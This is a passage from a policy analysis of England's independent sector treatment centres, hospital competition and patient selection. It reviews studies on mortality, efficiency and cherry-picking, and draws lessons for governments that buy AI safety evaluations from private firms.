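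That was a fair defence of buying in bulk from private companies, but the MPs had also asked whether the NHS needed private companies for this work. They thought it might have been cheaper to open more NHS treatment centres or keep NHS operating theatres open longer. The reply gave no figures for those options. The Committee had therefore shown that the case for the private centres was unproven, but not that they were a waste of money.

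The MPs also doubted that every area with a centre had needed one. The government answered that it had followed the regional estimates and that the centres had already carried out nearly 80,000 operations. This does not settle whether every centre was needed, because the NHS was leaving unused about a sixth of the operations the Department had bought based on those estimates.

The Committee thought that the threat of competition from the new centres might have pushed NHS hospitals to improve, and that this might even be the programme's most important contribution. But the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the Committee was surprised that the Department had not tried to measure the effect from the start. It agreed with the description of the original decision as "a leap in the dark". The government accepted that extra money and pressure on hospitals to treat people sooner had reduced waiting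 times, but maintained that the centres had helped. It promised to evaluate its reforms.

Good evidence on the centres was slow to arrive. In July 2014, when six contracts were still running, a minister told Parliament that the Department had made no recent formal assessment of whether the centres were effective or good value, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2014). Cooper and colleagues describe their 2016 paper as the first rigorous econometric study of how the first centres affected nearby public hospitals.

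The companies had to report on 26 indicators to the Department every month. The MPs counted eight that concerned clinical care, while the government counted ten, plus three that needed clinical input. An outside review in 2005 had found this monitoring more demanding than the NHS's own. But the data did not help anyone compare the companies with NHS treatment centres, because those centres did not report the same things. The MPs found no statistical evidence that standards differed, and they criticised opponents of the company-run centres for making alarmist claims based on anecdotes.

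They also complained that guaranteed payments gave the private centres an unfair advantage over NHS ones, some of which had spare capacity. The government denied that the private centres had clearly caused the spare capacity, but it agreed to modify the guarantee in the second wave. It had also analysed how the centres might affect existing hospitals, but refused to let the Committee see the analysis. It replied that the centres would account for at most 7.5% of planned operations by the end of the decade, and that no new centre would open without the regional health authority's support.

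### From compulsory competition to integrated care

The government replaced central contracts that guaranteed volumes with a simpler rule, known as "any qualified provider". Any organisation that met NHS standards and accepted the NHS price could join a list from which patients chose, but none was guaranteed a number of patients. The government first used this approach for planned hospital care, under the name "any willing provider", and from 2012 extended it to some community services, such as hearing tests.

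Shortly before it lost power in 2010, Labour partly retreated from competition and promised to treat the NHS as its "preferred provider". The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that followed instead gave competition a firmer basis in law through the Health and Social Care Act of 2012. The act also replaced 152 primary care trusts with 211 groups led by GPs, and made Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, responsible for preventing anti-competitive behaviour across the health service. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, had also wanted providers to compete on price, but he dropped that during the long fight over the bill.

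Private companies could now complain to Monitor or go to court if a purchaser excluded them. Virgin sued in 2016 after it failed to win a contract for children's services in Surrey. An AI company that lost a government testing contract might also sue.

Even so, purchasers seldom made providers compete for contracts. Lewis cites a study by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, which found that of 3,494 contracts from 2013–14, purchasers had put only 195 out to tender. Bodies outside the NHS won 45% of all the contracts, but NHS providers received 85% of the money. On the usual measure, private companies' share of the health budget rose from 2.8% in 2006–07 to 7.7% in 2016–17. Another estimate puts the independent sector's share of NHS spending at 26% in 2018–19. Such figures are hard to check because national data on individual contracts is lacking.

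In the boldest experiment, the company Circle won a ten-year contract in 2010 to run a whole NHS hospital, Hinchingbrooke. It handed the hospital back in 2015 with a deficit of £14 million, larger than when it took over. The contract had transferred less of the risk of failure than it might have seemed, because the NHS could not let the hospital close.

By then many managers and doctors blamed competition for splitting up care that needed to be coordinated. An elderly patient with diabetes and heart failure may need a GP, a hospital and a home nurse to work together, which is difficult if they are bidding against each other. In 2014 Simon Stevens, the head of NHS England, which ran the service nationally, published a plan to join these services up. He did so without waiting for Parliament to change the 2012 Act.

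Parliament eventually followed with the Health and Care Act of 2022, which replaced the GP-led groups with integrated care boards. These boards plan services with the hospitals they pay. Since January 2024, purchasers have also been freer to award contracts without a tender. Patients kept the right to choose a private provider for planned care.

### Private providers in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government elected in 2024 has continued to use private companies to shorten waiting lists, and it signed an agreement with the private hospital sector in January 2025. Its Health Bill would abolish NHS England and change some rules for NHS trusts and independent providers, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026). The bill reached committee stage in the House of Lords in October 2026. In *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, Collis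 (2026) calls it the first major NHS legislation since the 2022 Act. Collis works for the trade union UNISON, which fears that the bill will weaken public control.

Much of the newer private work would have broken the additionality rule in the first ISTC contracts. *Profiting from the Queue*, a report by EveryDoctor, which campaigns against the practice, says NHS trusts have paid almost £1 billion to companies that treat patients inside NHS hospitals, usually with NHS staff working extra shifts. A trust that pays for these shifts may be getting mostly longer hours from the same people rather than new capacity.

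Private assessments for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have also caused problems. In October 2026 the independent Fonagy review expressed "strong concerns about consistency and quality" and called for tighter regulation, according to The Lowdown's *Stronger controls on private providers of autism and ADHD services needed* (2026). The Lowdown is a campaigning site, but it was reporting an official review's findings. These assessments resemble AI evaluations more closely than hip operations do, because the buyer pays for an expert's judgement and cannot easily check it.

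### What forced hospitals to compete

GPs had to include a private provider among the choices they offered patients, and a public hospital lost the tariff payment for each patient who went to a nearby private centre. The hospital could not stop the centre from opening or lower its own price to win patients back. If its finances then got worse, its star rating and its chief executive's job were at risk.

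The pressure on a hospital depended on where it was. The centres did between 5% and 10% of NHS orthopaedic surgery nationally from 2006, but in some areas they were the local hospital's first competitor. The competition was also unequal, because the owner of a first-wave centre still got paid when patients stayed away, whereas an NHS hospital lost money.

The 2012 Act added legal compulsion to compete. In 2013 two public hospital trusts, in Bournemouth and Poole, wanted to merge to improve care, but the competition authorities stopped them. In that case the law forced public hospitals to compete with each other, rather than with private providers.

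The entry of private evaluators alone would not put this kind of pressure on a public AI institute. AISI charges no fee per test, so it would lose no income if a company took over some of its work. To recreate the pressure hospitals faced, the government would have to cut AISI's budget each time a test went to a private evaluator. The government would then have less expertise to judge the test results it had bought.

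## Did competition make hospital care better or worse?

In economists' models, competition improves hospitals if an extra patient brings in more money than the treatment costs and whoever chooses the hospital can see how good the care is. In the 1990s the second condition was not met, and heart-attack deaths were higher where hospitals had more rivals. After 2006 both conditions were closer to being met, and the pattern seems to have reversed. The results are less encouraging for planned operations, which are what hospitals compete for.

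### Price, cost and quality

Suppose the government pays a hospital a fixed price p per patient, and the hospital chooses its quality, q. Treating one patient at that quality costs c(q), and D(q) patients choose the hospital. Both rise with quality. The hospital's surplus is its margin on each patient times the number of patients:

(p − c(q)) · D(q)

If the hospital raises quality slightly, it attracts D′(q) extra patients and earns the margin on each of them. But it also has to spend an extra c′(q) on every patient it already had. The surplus is largest where the gain equals the cost, so that (p − c(q)) · D′(q) = c′(q) · D(q). Dividing both sides by D(q) gives:

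(p − c(q)) · D′(q)/D(q) = c′(q)

The term D′(q)/D(q) is the proportional rise in patients from a small improvement in quality, and it depends on whether the hospital has rivals nearby. If a hospital is the only one within reach, patients come anyway, so the term is close to zero and the hospital has little financial reason to improve. If there are three rivals nearby, the same improvement draws patients away from them. The left side of the equation is then larger than the right at the old level of quality, so the hospital gains by improving until the two are equal again.

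For example, suppose the price is £6,000, a basic operation costs the hospital £4,000, and each point of quality adds £100 to that cost. If each point attracts 10% more patients, the hospital makes the most profit at 10 points, where its margin is £1,000 per operation. If new rivals raise that 10% to 20%, it makes the most profit at 15 points, so patients get better care and the margin falls to £500.

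The argument fails if the price is below the cost of an extra patient. A hospital that cared only about money would not treat patients at a loss, but a public hospital might. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) describes an altruistic hospital whose quality is so high that each extra patient costs more than the price. When patients become free to choose, such a hospital may cut quality to avoid attracting more of them.

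In *Does hospital competition reduce rates of patient harm in the English NHS?*, a working paper for the competition authority, Whitehouse and Schiraldi (2019) expect most NHS hospitals to gain financially from extra patients. The NHS sets its tariff from average costs, which include buildings and equipment that a hospital has to pay for however many patients it treats.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

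Quality has a part that buyers see, such as waiting times, and a part they do not, such as how closely nurses watch a patient after surgery. Only the part they see affects how many patients come, and the condition above still applies to it. For the unseen part, D′ is zero, so the left side of the equation is zero and any spending on it reduces the surplus. A hospital that cared only about money would do the legal minimum. Real hospitals do more because their staff care about patients, but staff need time and money to do it.

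A hospital competing to shorten its waiting list may move nurses and managers away from work that nobody measures. Competition can also shrink the hospital's margin, as it did from £1,000 to £500 in the example, and that margin pays for care that brings in no patients. Bargaining over price increases the danger, as Allen argued.

Competition may also benefit patients a hospital does not compete for, if the hospital competes by hiring better managers or buying a better scanner. The theory does not settle which effect is larger, and much of the dispute about the NHS evidence is about this question.

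### Shorter waits and more deaths in the 1990s

The internal market of the 1990s, with its negotiated prices and scant data on quality, had the features that the theory warns about.

In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared places and periods with more and less competition to estimate its effect on hospital quality, which they measured by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Competition reduced waiting times, but heart-attack death rates were higher where hospitals faced more competition. They concluded that hospitals had improved their closely watched waiting times by cutting quality in ways that were not being measured.

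Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), an earlier version of the work, measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. This timing is good evidence that competition was responsible, because a permanent difference between city and country hospitals would not be expected to peak in that year. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

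Purchasers could not have reacted to these deaths. Propper, Burgess and Green report in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* that hospital death rates were not public in any form until 1999. A hospital might have lost a contract because of long waits, but it would not have lost one because of a rising death rate.

There are two reasons for caution. First, heart attacks are emergencies, and hospitals may have improved the planned care they were competing for, so care as a whole could have got better, as Propper and colleagues acknowledge. Second, it is a little odd that competition would have cost lives when Le Grand's own evaluation of the internal market found surprisingly little measurable change of any kind, because the incentives were too weak and the constraints too strong.

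Still, Bevan and Skellern (2011) point out in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* that few people disputed the finding. It agreed with the theory and with other evidence that the internal market had achieved little. They think the finding played a key part in Andrew Lansley's decision to drop his plan for price competition.

### Fewer heart-attack deaths after 2006

Two teams of economists studied the 2006 reforms. They reasoned that patient choice would matter more where patients could reach several hospitals, so they compared how death rates changed in areas with more and less competition.

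Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, studied 433,325 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. To measure competition, they drew a circle around each GP practice, based on how far its patients travelled for common planned operations, and calculated how concentrated those operations were among the hospitals inside it. Before the reforms, death rates fell at about the same pace in competitive and uncompetitive areas. Afterwards, they fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas that were one standard deviation more competitive. This is a big difference, since the national rate fell by about 0.6 points a year, from 15.6% in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reforms prevented about 300 deaths a year.

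Competitive areas are often cities, so something else about cities could explain the result. To test this, Cooper and colleagues replaced competition between hospitals with competition between secondary schools, which should have no effect on heart attacks, and found none. They also compared cities with other places, and the estimated effect was half the size of the main one and not statistically significant. This result is less reassuring than the schools test, because half the effect is still a lot for a variable that does not measure competition. When they estimated each year separately, only 2007 showed a clear effect.

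*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Good hospitals attract patients from further away, which can make their local market look more or less competitive than it is. The paper therefore measured competition using predictions of where patients would go, based on factors such as distance and hospital size but not quality. It used a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares, where a lower number means more competition. A hospital whose index was 10% lower had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower, a difference of about a third of a percentage point.

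Gaynor and colleagues also found fewer deaths from all causes in competitive areas, even when they left out heart attacks. Patients went home sooner and spending did not rise. Hospitals with low death rates in 2003 gained more patients than those with high rates, as the theory requires. But competition had no detectable effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. Without statistical controls, the main heart-attack result is less than half as large and not statistically significant, although the result for deaths from all causes still holds.

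Better management could explain the link between competition for planned surgery and the survival of emergency patients. Bloom and colleagues, whose work Bevan and Skellern review, found that one additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and cut its heart-attack deaths by 9.5%. To separate cause from effect, they used the fact that marginal constituencies have more hospitals because governments avoid closing hospitals there. Bevan and Skellern offer another explanation, that a hospital safe from closure may do better simply because it is stable.

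The most detailed later study casts doubt on the heart-attack result. Moscelli and colleagues followed 288,279 heart-attack patients, 214,103 stroke patients and 91,005 patients with broken hips up to 2010–11. They distinguished between types of heart attack, some of which are much deadlier than others, and allowed the effects of things like age to change after 2006. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Deaths after a broken hip fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, but the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.22 points.

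Differences in method might explain why the studies disagree. Moscelli and colleagues counted deaths both in and out of hospital and left out patients over 74, whereas Cooper and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital and included patients up to the age of 100. But if competition was saving hundreds of heart-attack patients a year, the result should not be so sensitive to these choices. It seems safer to conclude that competition at fixed prices did not repeat the harm of the 1990s, and may have done some good.

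Even if competition improved care, it is unclear which part of the reform was responsible. The government made several changes within a few years, including fixed prices and private centres, while NHS funding grew by about 5% a year. Propper, whose review is broadly favourable to the reforms, says researchers cannot yet separate the effects of these changes. No one has compared the gains with the full cost of running the market, either.

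### Are heart-attack deaths a good measure of quality?

Ambulances generally take heart-attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so hospitals do not compete for them. Bevan and Skellern argue that studies of heart-attack deaths therefore cannot show how patient choice affected planned surgery, the care patients were choosing. A hospital can have an excellent heart unit and a poor orthopaedic one. They found no significant relationship between English hospitals' overall death rates in 2009–10 and the improvements patients reported after hip replacements and hernia repairs.

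They add that competition for planned surgery could just as plausibly have distracted managers from emergency care. A national programme launched in 2000 had also greatly improved the treatment of heart disease, which could explain the fall in deaths instead.

The economists chose heart-attack deaths partly because heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital. If they did, the best hospitals might attract the sickest patients and look worse than they were. Heart attacks are also common, often fatal and responsive to prompt treatment, and hospitals can't easily manipulate the figures. Cooper and colleagues note that hospitals with more heart-attack deaths also tended to have higher death rates overall (a correlation of 0.33).

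Bevan and Skellern acknowledge that Gaynor and colleagues had a good answer on the national programme. When they accounted for clot-dissolving drugs, ambulance response times and other parts of the programme, the estimated benefit of competition grew. Use of these drugs had increased mainly in rural areas, where competition was weaker, so estimates that ignored the programme had understated the effect of competition.

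The economists have a weaker case on whether heart-attack deaths reflect the rest of a hospital's work. A correlation of 0.33 is low for a measure meant to represent a whole hospital. Propper cites a comparison of 16 quality indicators across English hospitals in which the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.32. Heart-attack deaths are therefore useful for detecting whether competition damaged care that hospitals were not competing for, but are much weaker evidence of whether it improved the care they were competing for. Bevan and Skellern read the evidence similarly, and take the main finding to be that patient choice did not reduce quality elsewhere in the hospital.

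### Planned operations

Studies of planned surgery have found little benefit from competition. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the choice reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. They think the likely reason is that the tariff caused hospitals larger losses on these operations, which is the case in which the model predicts that competition lowers quality. *Market structure, patient choice and hospital quality for elective patients*, a working paper on the same reform, measured quality by emergency readmissions, which became more common after hip and knee replacements but not after heart bypass surgery.

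A similar case from the United States suggests that a fixed price protects quality only if it is high enough. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of California in which more competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The researchers blamed Medicare for paying hospitals too little for these patients.

*Association between market concentration of hospitals and patient health gain* (2015), by Feng and colleagues, used questionnaires in which patients rated their pain and mobility before and after a hip replacement. Across 337 hospitals in 2011–12, it found no statistically significant link between competition and how much patients improved. According to the Office of Health Economics' *Competition and Outcomes in the NHS*, the less severe half of patients did slightly better in less competitive areas, although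 the evidence was weak. Feng and colleagues' study covers a single year, so it cannot show what happened when the NHS introduced patient choice.

Skellern later found that competition may have reduced the gains that patients reported. Whitehouse and Schiraldi summarise the argument that hospitals had reason to improve emergency care at the expense of planned care. This would fit the findings on hips. After the reform, competition seems to have reduced deaths among patients with broken hips but worsened the results of planned hip replacements, even though surgeons usually treat a broken hip by replacing it, often in the same department and with the same staff as a planned replacement.

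### Falls, bedsores and blood clots

Whitehouse and Schiraldi found the result most favourable to competition. They counted four harms that patients suffered in hospital: falls, pressure ulcers (bedsores), blood clots and urinary infections. Their data covered about 1.2 million patient records from 2013 to 2015. An eye department may have several rivals nearby while the maternity unit in the same NHS trust has none, so they compared departments within each trust. This removes the influence of anything that affects the whole trust, such as its finances or the age of its buildings.

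Losing one rival would raise the rate of harm in the median department by an estimated 41%. If the department lost its only rival, the rate would rise by an estimated 182%.

These figures are probably too high. A simple comparison gives an effect less than a tenth as large. The authors prefer the larger estimate because it corrects for good departments attracting patients from further away. That is a real problem, but the result depends almost entirely on the correction. When they allowed for errors being related within each trust, the main result was only weakly significant and the version using the concentration index was not significant. The same method implies that losing a rival would raise deaths in hospital by 55% in the median department. Between 1997 and 2005, mergers cut the median number of hospitals in a local market from seven to five. Propper reports that they brought no clinical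 benefit, but does not mention a rise in deaths on anything like that scale.

The direction of the result is still plausible, and it fits the theory that competition should help most with visible aspects of quality. Whitehouse and Schiraldi chose these harms partly because they were more visible than other measures, and hospitals displayed the figures on their wards. But they also cite an analysis of internal documents which found that hospital boards discussed regulation much more often than competition.

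### Outsourcing and treatable deaths

Most of these studies are about competition between public hospitals for patients. *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates* (Goodair and Reeves, 2022) examines what happened when local purchasers spent more of their money on private companies. This spending is closer to buying AI safety evaluations, because the purchasers awarded many of the contracts themselves.

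Researchers collected records of 645,674 contracts, worth £204 billion, from 173 local purchasing groups between 2013 and 2020. They compared each group's spending on for-profit companies with its rate of treatable deaths, which good and timely care should prevent. Areas that outsourced more had more of these deaths afterwards. The researchers estimated that 557 treatable deaths were associated with the increase in outsourcing, with a margin of error from 153 to 961.

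The study cannot establish that the companies caused the deaths, as Goodair and Reeves themselves say. It compares areas, so it does not show whether the people who died had been treated by a private company. *Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate*, a review of European evidence, points out that the study also lacked information on how complex the patients' cases were and which services the purchasers had bought. The same review cites a Spanish study in which, after adjusting for risk, heart bypass patients were less likely to die in outsourced hospitals than in publicly managed ones.

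Spending cuts could have explained both the outsourcing and the deaths, if the areas with the tightest budgets had turned to private companies. *‘Two sides of the same coin’?*, a later study of the same years, found no link between an area's public funding and how much it outsourced. That makes this explanation less likely, but there could be others, such as areas outsourcing more because their hospitals were already struggling. The evidence linking outsourcing to deaths is a reason to monitor outsourced services closely, but it is too weak to use for estimating how outsourcing affects quality.

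### What can the buyer of an AI evaluation see?

A government that pays for an AI evaluation can check the price, the delivery date, the length of the report, the number of tests and the evaluators' qualifications, but it cannot see which dangers the evaluators missed.

Suppose two firms test the same model and both report that it gives no serious help with biological weapons. One spent two months trying different prompts and tools to get the model's best performance, and the other spent a week. If the model is dangerous, the quicker firm is more likely to have missed the danger, but its report may look just as good. That firm could also have bid less for the contract and finished sooner. A government choosing between the two on price and speed would be in the same position as NHS purchasers in the 1990s, who could see hospitals' waiting times but not their death rates.

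If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is dangerous, the government would get some warning of the error, because the developer has every reason to object and show why. But if the evaluator wrongly reports that the model is safe, the developer probably won't complain, and may not even know. Over time, evaluators would learn that false alarms cause them trouble and missed dangers usually do not.

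Hospitals recorded their heart-attack deaths, so researchers could later measure how competition had affected them. If an AI evaluator misses a danger, it goes unrecorded unless another evaluator retests the model, or somebody misuses the model and investigators trace the harm back to it. The most serious dangers are also the rarest, so even a careless evaluator could work for years without an obvious failure.

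England responded to the problems of the 1990s by fixing prices and publishing more information about quality. A government could easily fix the fee for an AI evaluation, which would stop evaluators from winning work by testing less thoroughly and charging less. But they would still compete on the aspects of quality the government could see, and would keep whatever they saved on the others. The fee would also have to cover the cost of a thorough test, or the most careful evaluators would lose money on each contract.

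Publishing results would help less in AI safety evaluation than it did in the NHS. Cooper and colleagues argue that GPs can judge hospitals because they see many patients return from the same surgeons. A government might buy only a few dozen evaluations a year and would seldom learn which were wrong.

Competition might still improve the unseen part of the work, as better management may have done in hospitals. An evaluator that built better automated tools to win contracts could finish sooner and find more dangers. With the same tools, though, speed and thoroughness conflict more directly in AI testing than they did in the NHS. A hospital can sometimes shorten its waiting list for hip operations without neglecting its heart-attack patients, but an evaluator that stops sooner has less time to look for dangers.

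## Did private providers take the easy cases, and would AI evaluators do the same?

Private surgical centres treated healthier patients than NHS hospitals, largely because their contracts let them turn sicker ones away. The best study of the first centres found that nearby public hospitals worked faster but ended up with sicker patients. AI evaluators paid a flat fee would have a similar reason to prefer cheap tests, and costs probably differ more between easy and hard evaluations than between easy and hard cases in routine surgery.

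### How a single price rewards easy cases

Suppose 100 people need the same operation. Eighty are otherwise healthy and cost £800 each to treat. The other 20 also have heart disease or diabetes, need more care, and cost £2,000 each. The total is £104,000. If the government sets the tariff at the average cost, it pays £1,040 per patient, and a hospital that treats all 100 breaks even. Then a private centre opens nearby and takes 60 of the healthy patients.

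| | Patients | Cost of treatment | Income from the tariff | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital before | 80 easy, 20 hard | £104,000 | £104,000 | £0 |
| Private centre | 60 easy | £48,000 | £62,400 | +£14,400 |
| Public hospital after | 20 easy, 20 hard | £56,000 | £41,600 | −£14,400 |

The hospital's average cost rises from £1,040 to £1,400, although it treats each patient exactly as it did before. Treating all 100 patients still costs £104,000, so neither provider has become more efficient, and the private centre gains only what the hospital loses. But an official who compared the centre's average cost of £800 with the hospital's £1,400 might decide that the centre was better run.

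The next year could be worse if the government in the example set its tariff as England did, using the costs that NHS hospitals reported but not the private providers' costs. The tariff would rise to £1,400, the centre would make £600 on each healthy patient instead of £240, and taxpayers would pay £140,000 for £104,000 of treatment. Nationally, the effect is much weaker while private providers do only a small share of the work, because most easy cases still count towards the NHS average. *Establishing a Fair Playing Field for Payment by Results* (Mason, Miraldo and colleagues, 2008), a report that the Department of Health paid for, suggested collecting the private providers' costs as well.

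A single price does no harm if expensive patients turn up at random, since a provider with enough patients will get a typical mix of expensive and cheap ones. It becomes a problem when one type of provider regularly gets the patients who cost less to treat. More detailed price categories help, but Street, Sivey and colleagues (2010), in *Are English treatment centres treating less complex patients?*, point out that no set of categories can capture every difference between patients.

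### Which patients the centres could refuse

The centres' contracts allowed them to refuse patients on listed grounds. The lists varied from centre to centre and were confidential, but Mason and her colleagues obtained enough of them to describe their contents. Many of the grounds were medical, such as obesity, a recent heart attack, an MRSA infection or earlier trouble with anaesthetics. Others concerned mental health, including dementia, learning difficulties and addiction. Some were social, and a centre might refuse someone who had nobody to look after them at home, had no telephone they could reach at all hours, had missed an earlier appointment or was in prison.

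One of the most important grounds for refusing a patient was a high score on the scale anaesthetists use to rate fitness for surgery, which runs from 1, for a healthy person, to 5, for someone close to death. The centres could typically refuse anyone who scored 3 or more, which means a severe illness affecting the whole body, though they did treat a few of these patients. According to registry figures that Cooper and colleagues cite, 20% of hip replacement patients at NHS hospitals in 2010 scored 3 or 4, compared with 6% at the centres. For knee replacements, the figures were 19% and 8%.

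### How different were the patients?

*Private sector treatment centres are treating less complex patients than the NHS* (Mason, Street and Verzulli, 2010) compared adults who received planned treatment at the centres and in the NHS in 2007–08, using the 30 payment categories that made up most of the centres' properly recorded work. Within those categories, NHS patients had more illnesses, underwent more procedures and were more likely to come from poor areas, but the two groups did not differ significantly in age. Anekwe, reporting the study for the doctors' magazine Pulse, put the average gap at 0.59 diagnoses and 0.51 procedures per patient.

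Private providers recorded no diagnosis for 36% of their patients, compared with less than 1% for the NHS. Leaving out a patient's diabetes makes that patient look healthier, so these omissions may have exaggerated the gap in diagnosed illness between private and NHS patients. Poor records cannot explain the gap in poverty, which the researchers worked out from where patients lived, or the gap in fitness for surgery, which comes from a separate register. A private company could also keep good records. In 2006–07 the Shepton Mallet centre left only 1% of its cases without a proper payment category, while several other large centres left all of theirs without one.

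The 2008 report by Mason and colleagues also found sorting at treatment centres that the NHS ran itself. Patients there, too, came from better-off areas than patients at ordinary NHS hospitals and went home sooner. Some sorting therefore results from moving routine surgery out of general hospitals, whoever owns the treatment centre.

*Outcomes of elective surgery undertaken in independent sector treatment centres* (Chard, Kuczawski and colleagues, BMJ, 2011) found smaller differences. The study surveyed patients of 25 private centres and 72 NHS providers before and after surgery, including nearly 20,000 who were having a hip or knee replaced. Patients at the private centres were only slightly healthier, richer and less disabled by their bad joint. The two groups were less than one point apart on a 48-point scale of pain and mobility before surgery.

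After adjusting for such differences, Chard and colleagues found that the private centres' patients did slightly better. They scored 1.7 points higher after a hip replacement and 0.9 points higher after a knee replacement, and they reported fewer complications. The differences in score would probably have to be four or five times as large for patients to notice them. The private centres' patients might have done better because they were fitter in ways the study could not adjust for. The fitness score was missing for 30% of the joint replacement patients and body mass index for 65%.

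Chard and colleagues concluded that their results "lessen concerns" about cherry-picking, which is a bit generous to the private centres. They point to the small gap in how bad patients' joints were, but a hip replacement costs more mainly when the patient has other illnesses. Two patients can have equally painful hips when only one has a failing heart. The fitness scores the study managed to collect also showed healthier patients at the private centres.

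Jan van der Meulen, who led the research, told Pulse that the easier mix of patients was expected and in line with the contracts. A GP leader called the same results clear evidence of a "two tier NHS". Both could be right, because the contracts created the two tiers.

### What happened to the hospitals next door

None of these comparisons proves that public hospitals lost their easy patients, because some people who went to a private centre might otherwise have paid for surgery themselves or gone without. The number of NHS hip replacements did grow faster in areas that got a centre.

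In their 2016 study, Cooper and colleagues therefore examined the public hospitals instead. Using the records of about 143,000 hip and knee replacements in patients aged 55 or over, they compared 2004–05, the last year before the centres they studied opened, with 2008–09. Of the 161 hospital sites, 11 had a centre very close by, less than a kilometre away on average. Another 49 had one further away but within the area their patients came from, and 101 had none. If the centres affected the public hospitals, the 11 sites should have changed more than the 101.

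This reasoning works only if length of stay at the 11 hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way as at the others. The government wanted centres where waiting lists were long, so the locations were not random. But patients' waiting times were almost unrelated to their length of stay, and before the centres opened, length of stay was changing at much the same rate in all three groups.

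Cooper and colleagues measured efficiency by the time between a patient's admission and the operation. Patients rarely have a medical reason to be admitted the day before a hip replacement, so an overnight wait usually means that the hospital failed to get the patient, the surgeon and a free operating theatre together on the same day. Patients' age, health and background explained less than 1% of the variation in this wait, compared with 14% of the variation in the time they spent recovering. So a hospital could not easily look efficient just by having healthier patients.

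At the 11 hospitals, the stay before surgery fell by 16% more than at hospitals with no centre nearby, or about a quarter of a day per patient. The share of patients who had surgery on the day they arrived rose by an extra 24 percentage points, when it was already rising quickly almost everywhere. Deaths from heart attacks did not go up, so the hospitals do not seem to have gained speed by neglecting emergencies.

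Their patients also became sicker. Cooper and colleagues used the Charlson score, which runs from 0 to 6 and reflects illnesses likely to kill a patient within ten years. It rose by 12.3% more at the 11 hospitals than at those with no centre nearby. The share of patients with a score of at least 3 rose by an extra 6.6 percentage points. The tariff at the time did not adequately allow for how sick patients were, so the hospitals were not paid enough extra to treat these costlier patients.

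The results come from only 11 hospitals. Both effects kept the same direction in the main alternative analyses, but neither was statistically significant in all of them. The gain in speed was no longer significant when the researchers measured distance on a continuous scale instead of in three groups, and the rise in sickness was no longer significant when they used two years of data on each side instead of one. The researchers also suggest that longer recoveries outweighed the time saved before surgery, but the evidence for longer recoveries is weaker than the evidence for the other two effects.

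The sickness score rose by about a third across the country in four years, while patients' average age hardly changed. Much of that rise probably came from hospitals recording more illnesses. If the hospitals next to private centres improved their record-keeping faster than others, part of the 12.3% reflects better records and not sicker patients.

These 11 hospitals showed no clear fall in the number of patients they treated, while the 49 hospitals further away lost about 15% of theirs. This is also odd because, in the worked example, the public hospital shrinks as its easy patients leave. Perhaps the 11 hospitals filled the empty places from their long waiting lists, with people who were sicker on average.

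A later reform had milder effects. Between 2007 and 2009, NHS patients gained the right to go to existing private hospitals at the NHS price. In a preliminary paper, *Mixed Public-Private Provision in Healthcare*, Burn (2023) compared areas with more and fewer of these hospitals. Areas with more had shorter waits and fewer emergency readmissions. Public hospitals there treated slightly more complex cases. Their average costs did not detectably rise, but the cost estimates are imprecise.

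Burn thinks the private hospitals helped mainly by relieving crowded public ones, and finds much weaker evidence that competition was responsible. Reduced crowding is a less convincing explanation for the faster surgery in the 2016 study, because the hospitals that sped up were still treating about as many patients as before.

The private hospitals in Burn's study were mostly in richer areas. A provider in a richer area tends to get healthier patients even if it never refuses anyone, so banning refusals would not end the sorting of patients by health. Burn estimates that the richest fifth of patients gained about twice as much from the reform as the poorest fifth.

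### Should a centre without intensive care take difficult patients?

The private centres can be defended for taking simpler cases because most had no intensive care unit. If a patient with a weak heart had complications during surgery, the centre would have had to send them elsewhere by ambulance. Anne Mason, whose research had shown that the centres treated simpler cases, told Anekwe that this might be "entirely appropriate". Chard and colleagues add that routine surgery may improve when it is kept apart from emergencies, because staff have a more predictable day.

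This is a good defence of many of the refusals, but not all of them. Nobody should put a patient with a pacemaker in a scanner that could interfere with it. Mason and her co-authors found the reason for some other medical exclusions less obvious. A history of missed appointments has nothing to do with intensive care, but patients who have one are more likely to waste a slot that the centre has paid to staff.

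Even when a refusal is medically right, the centre should not get the average price. In the worked example, the centre gains £14,400 whether it turns patients away out of greed or caution. The 2008 report therefore recommended a lower tariff for any provider, private or public, with a list of exclusions, and the size of the cut would depend on the exclusions. Cooper and colleagues likewise accept that it could be efficient for simple centres to treat simple cases, if hospitals are paid enough for the other cases.

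Providers can also choose which types of work to take on. The Health Foundation's *Waiting for NHS hospital care* (2023) found that private providers' share of NHS cataract operations rose from 32% to 51% between February 2020 and February 2022. Their share of more varied and complicated procedures on the back of the eye rose only from 12% to 14%. Cataract surgery is quick, and patients usually go home the same day, so it is easy to do in large numbers. A company that specialises in it does not have to turn away difficult retina patients, because they will go elsewhere.

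### Complicated cataracts

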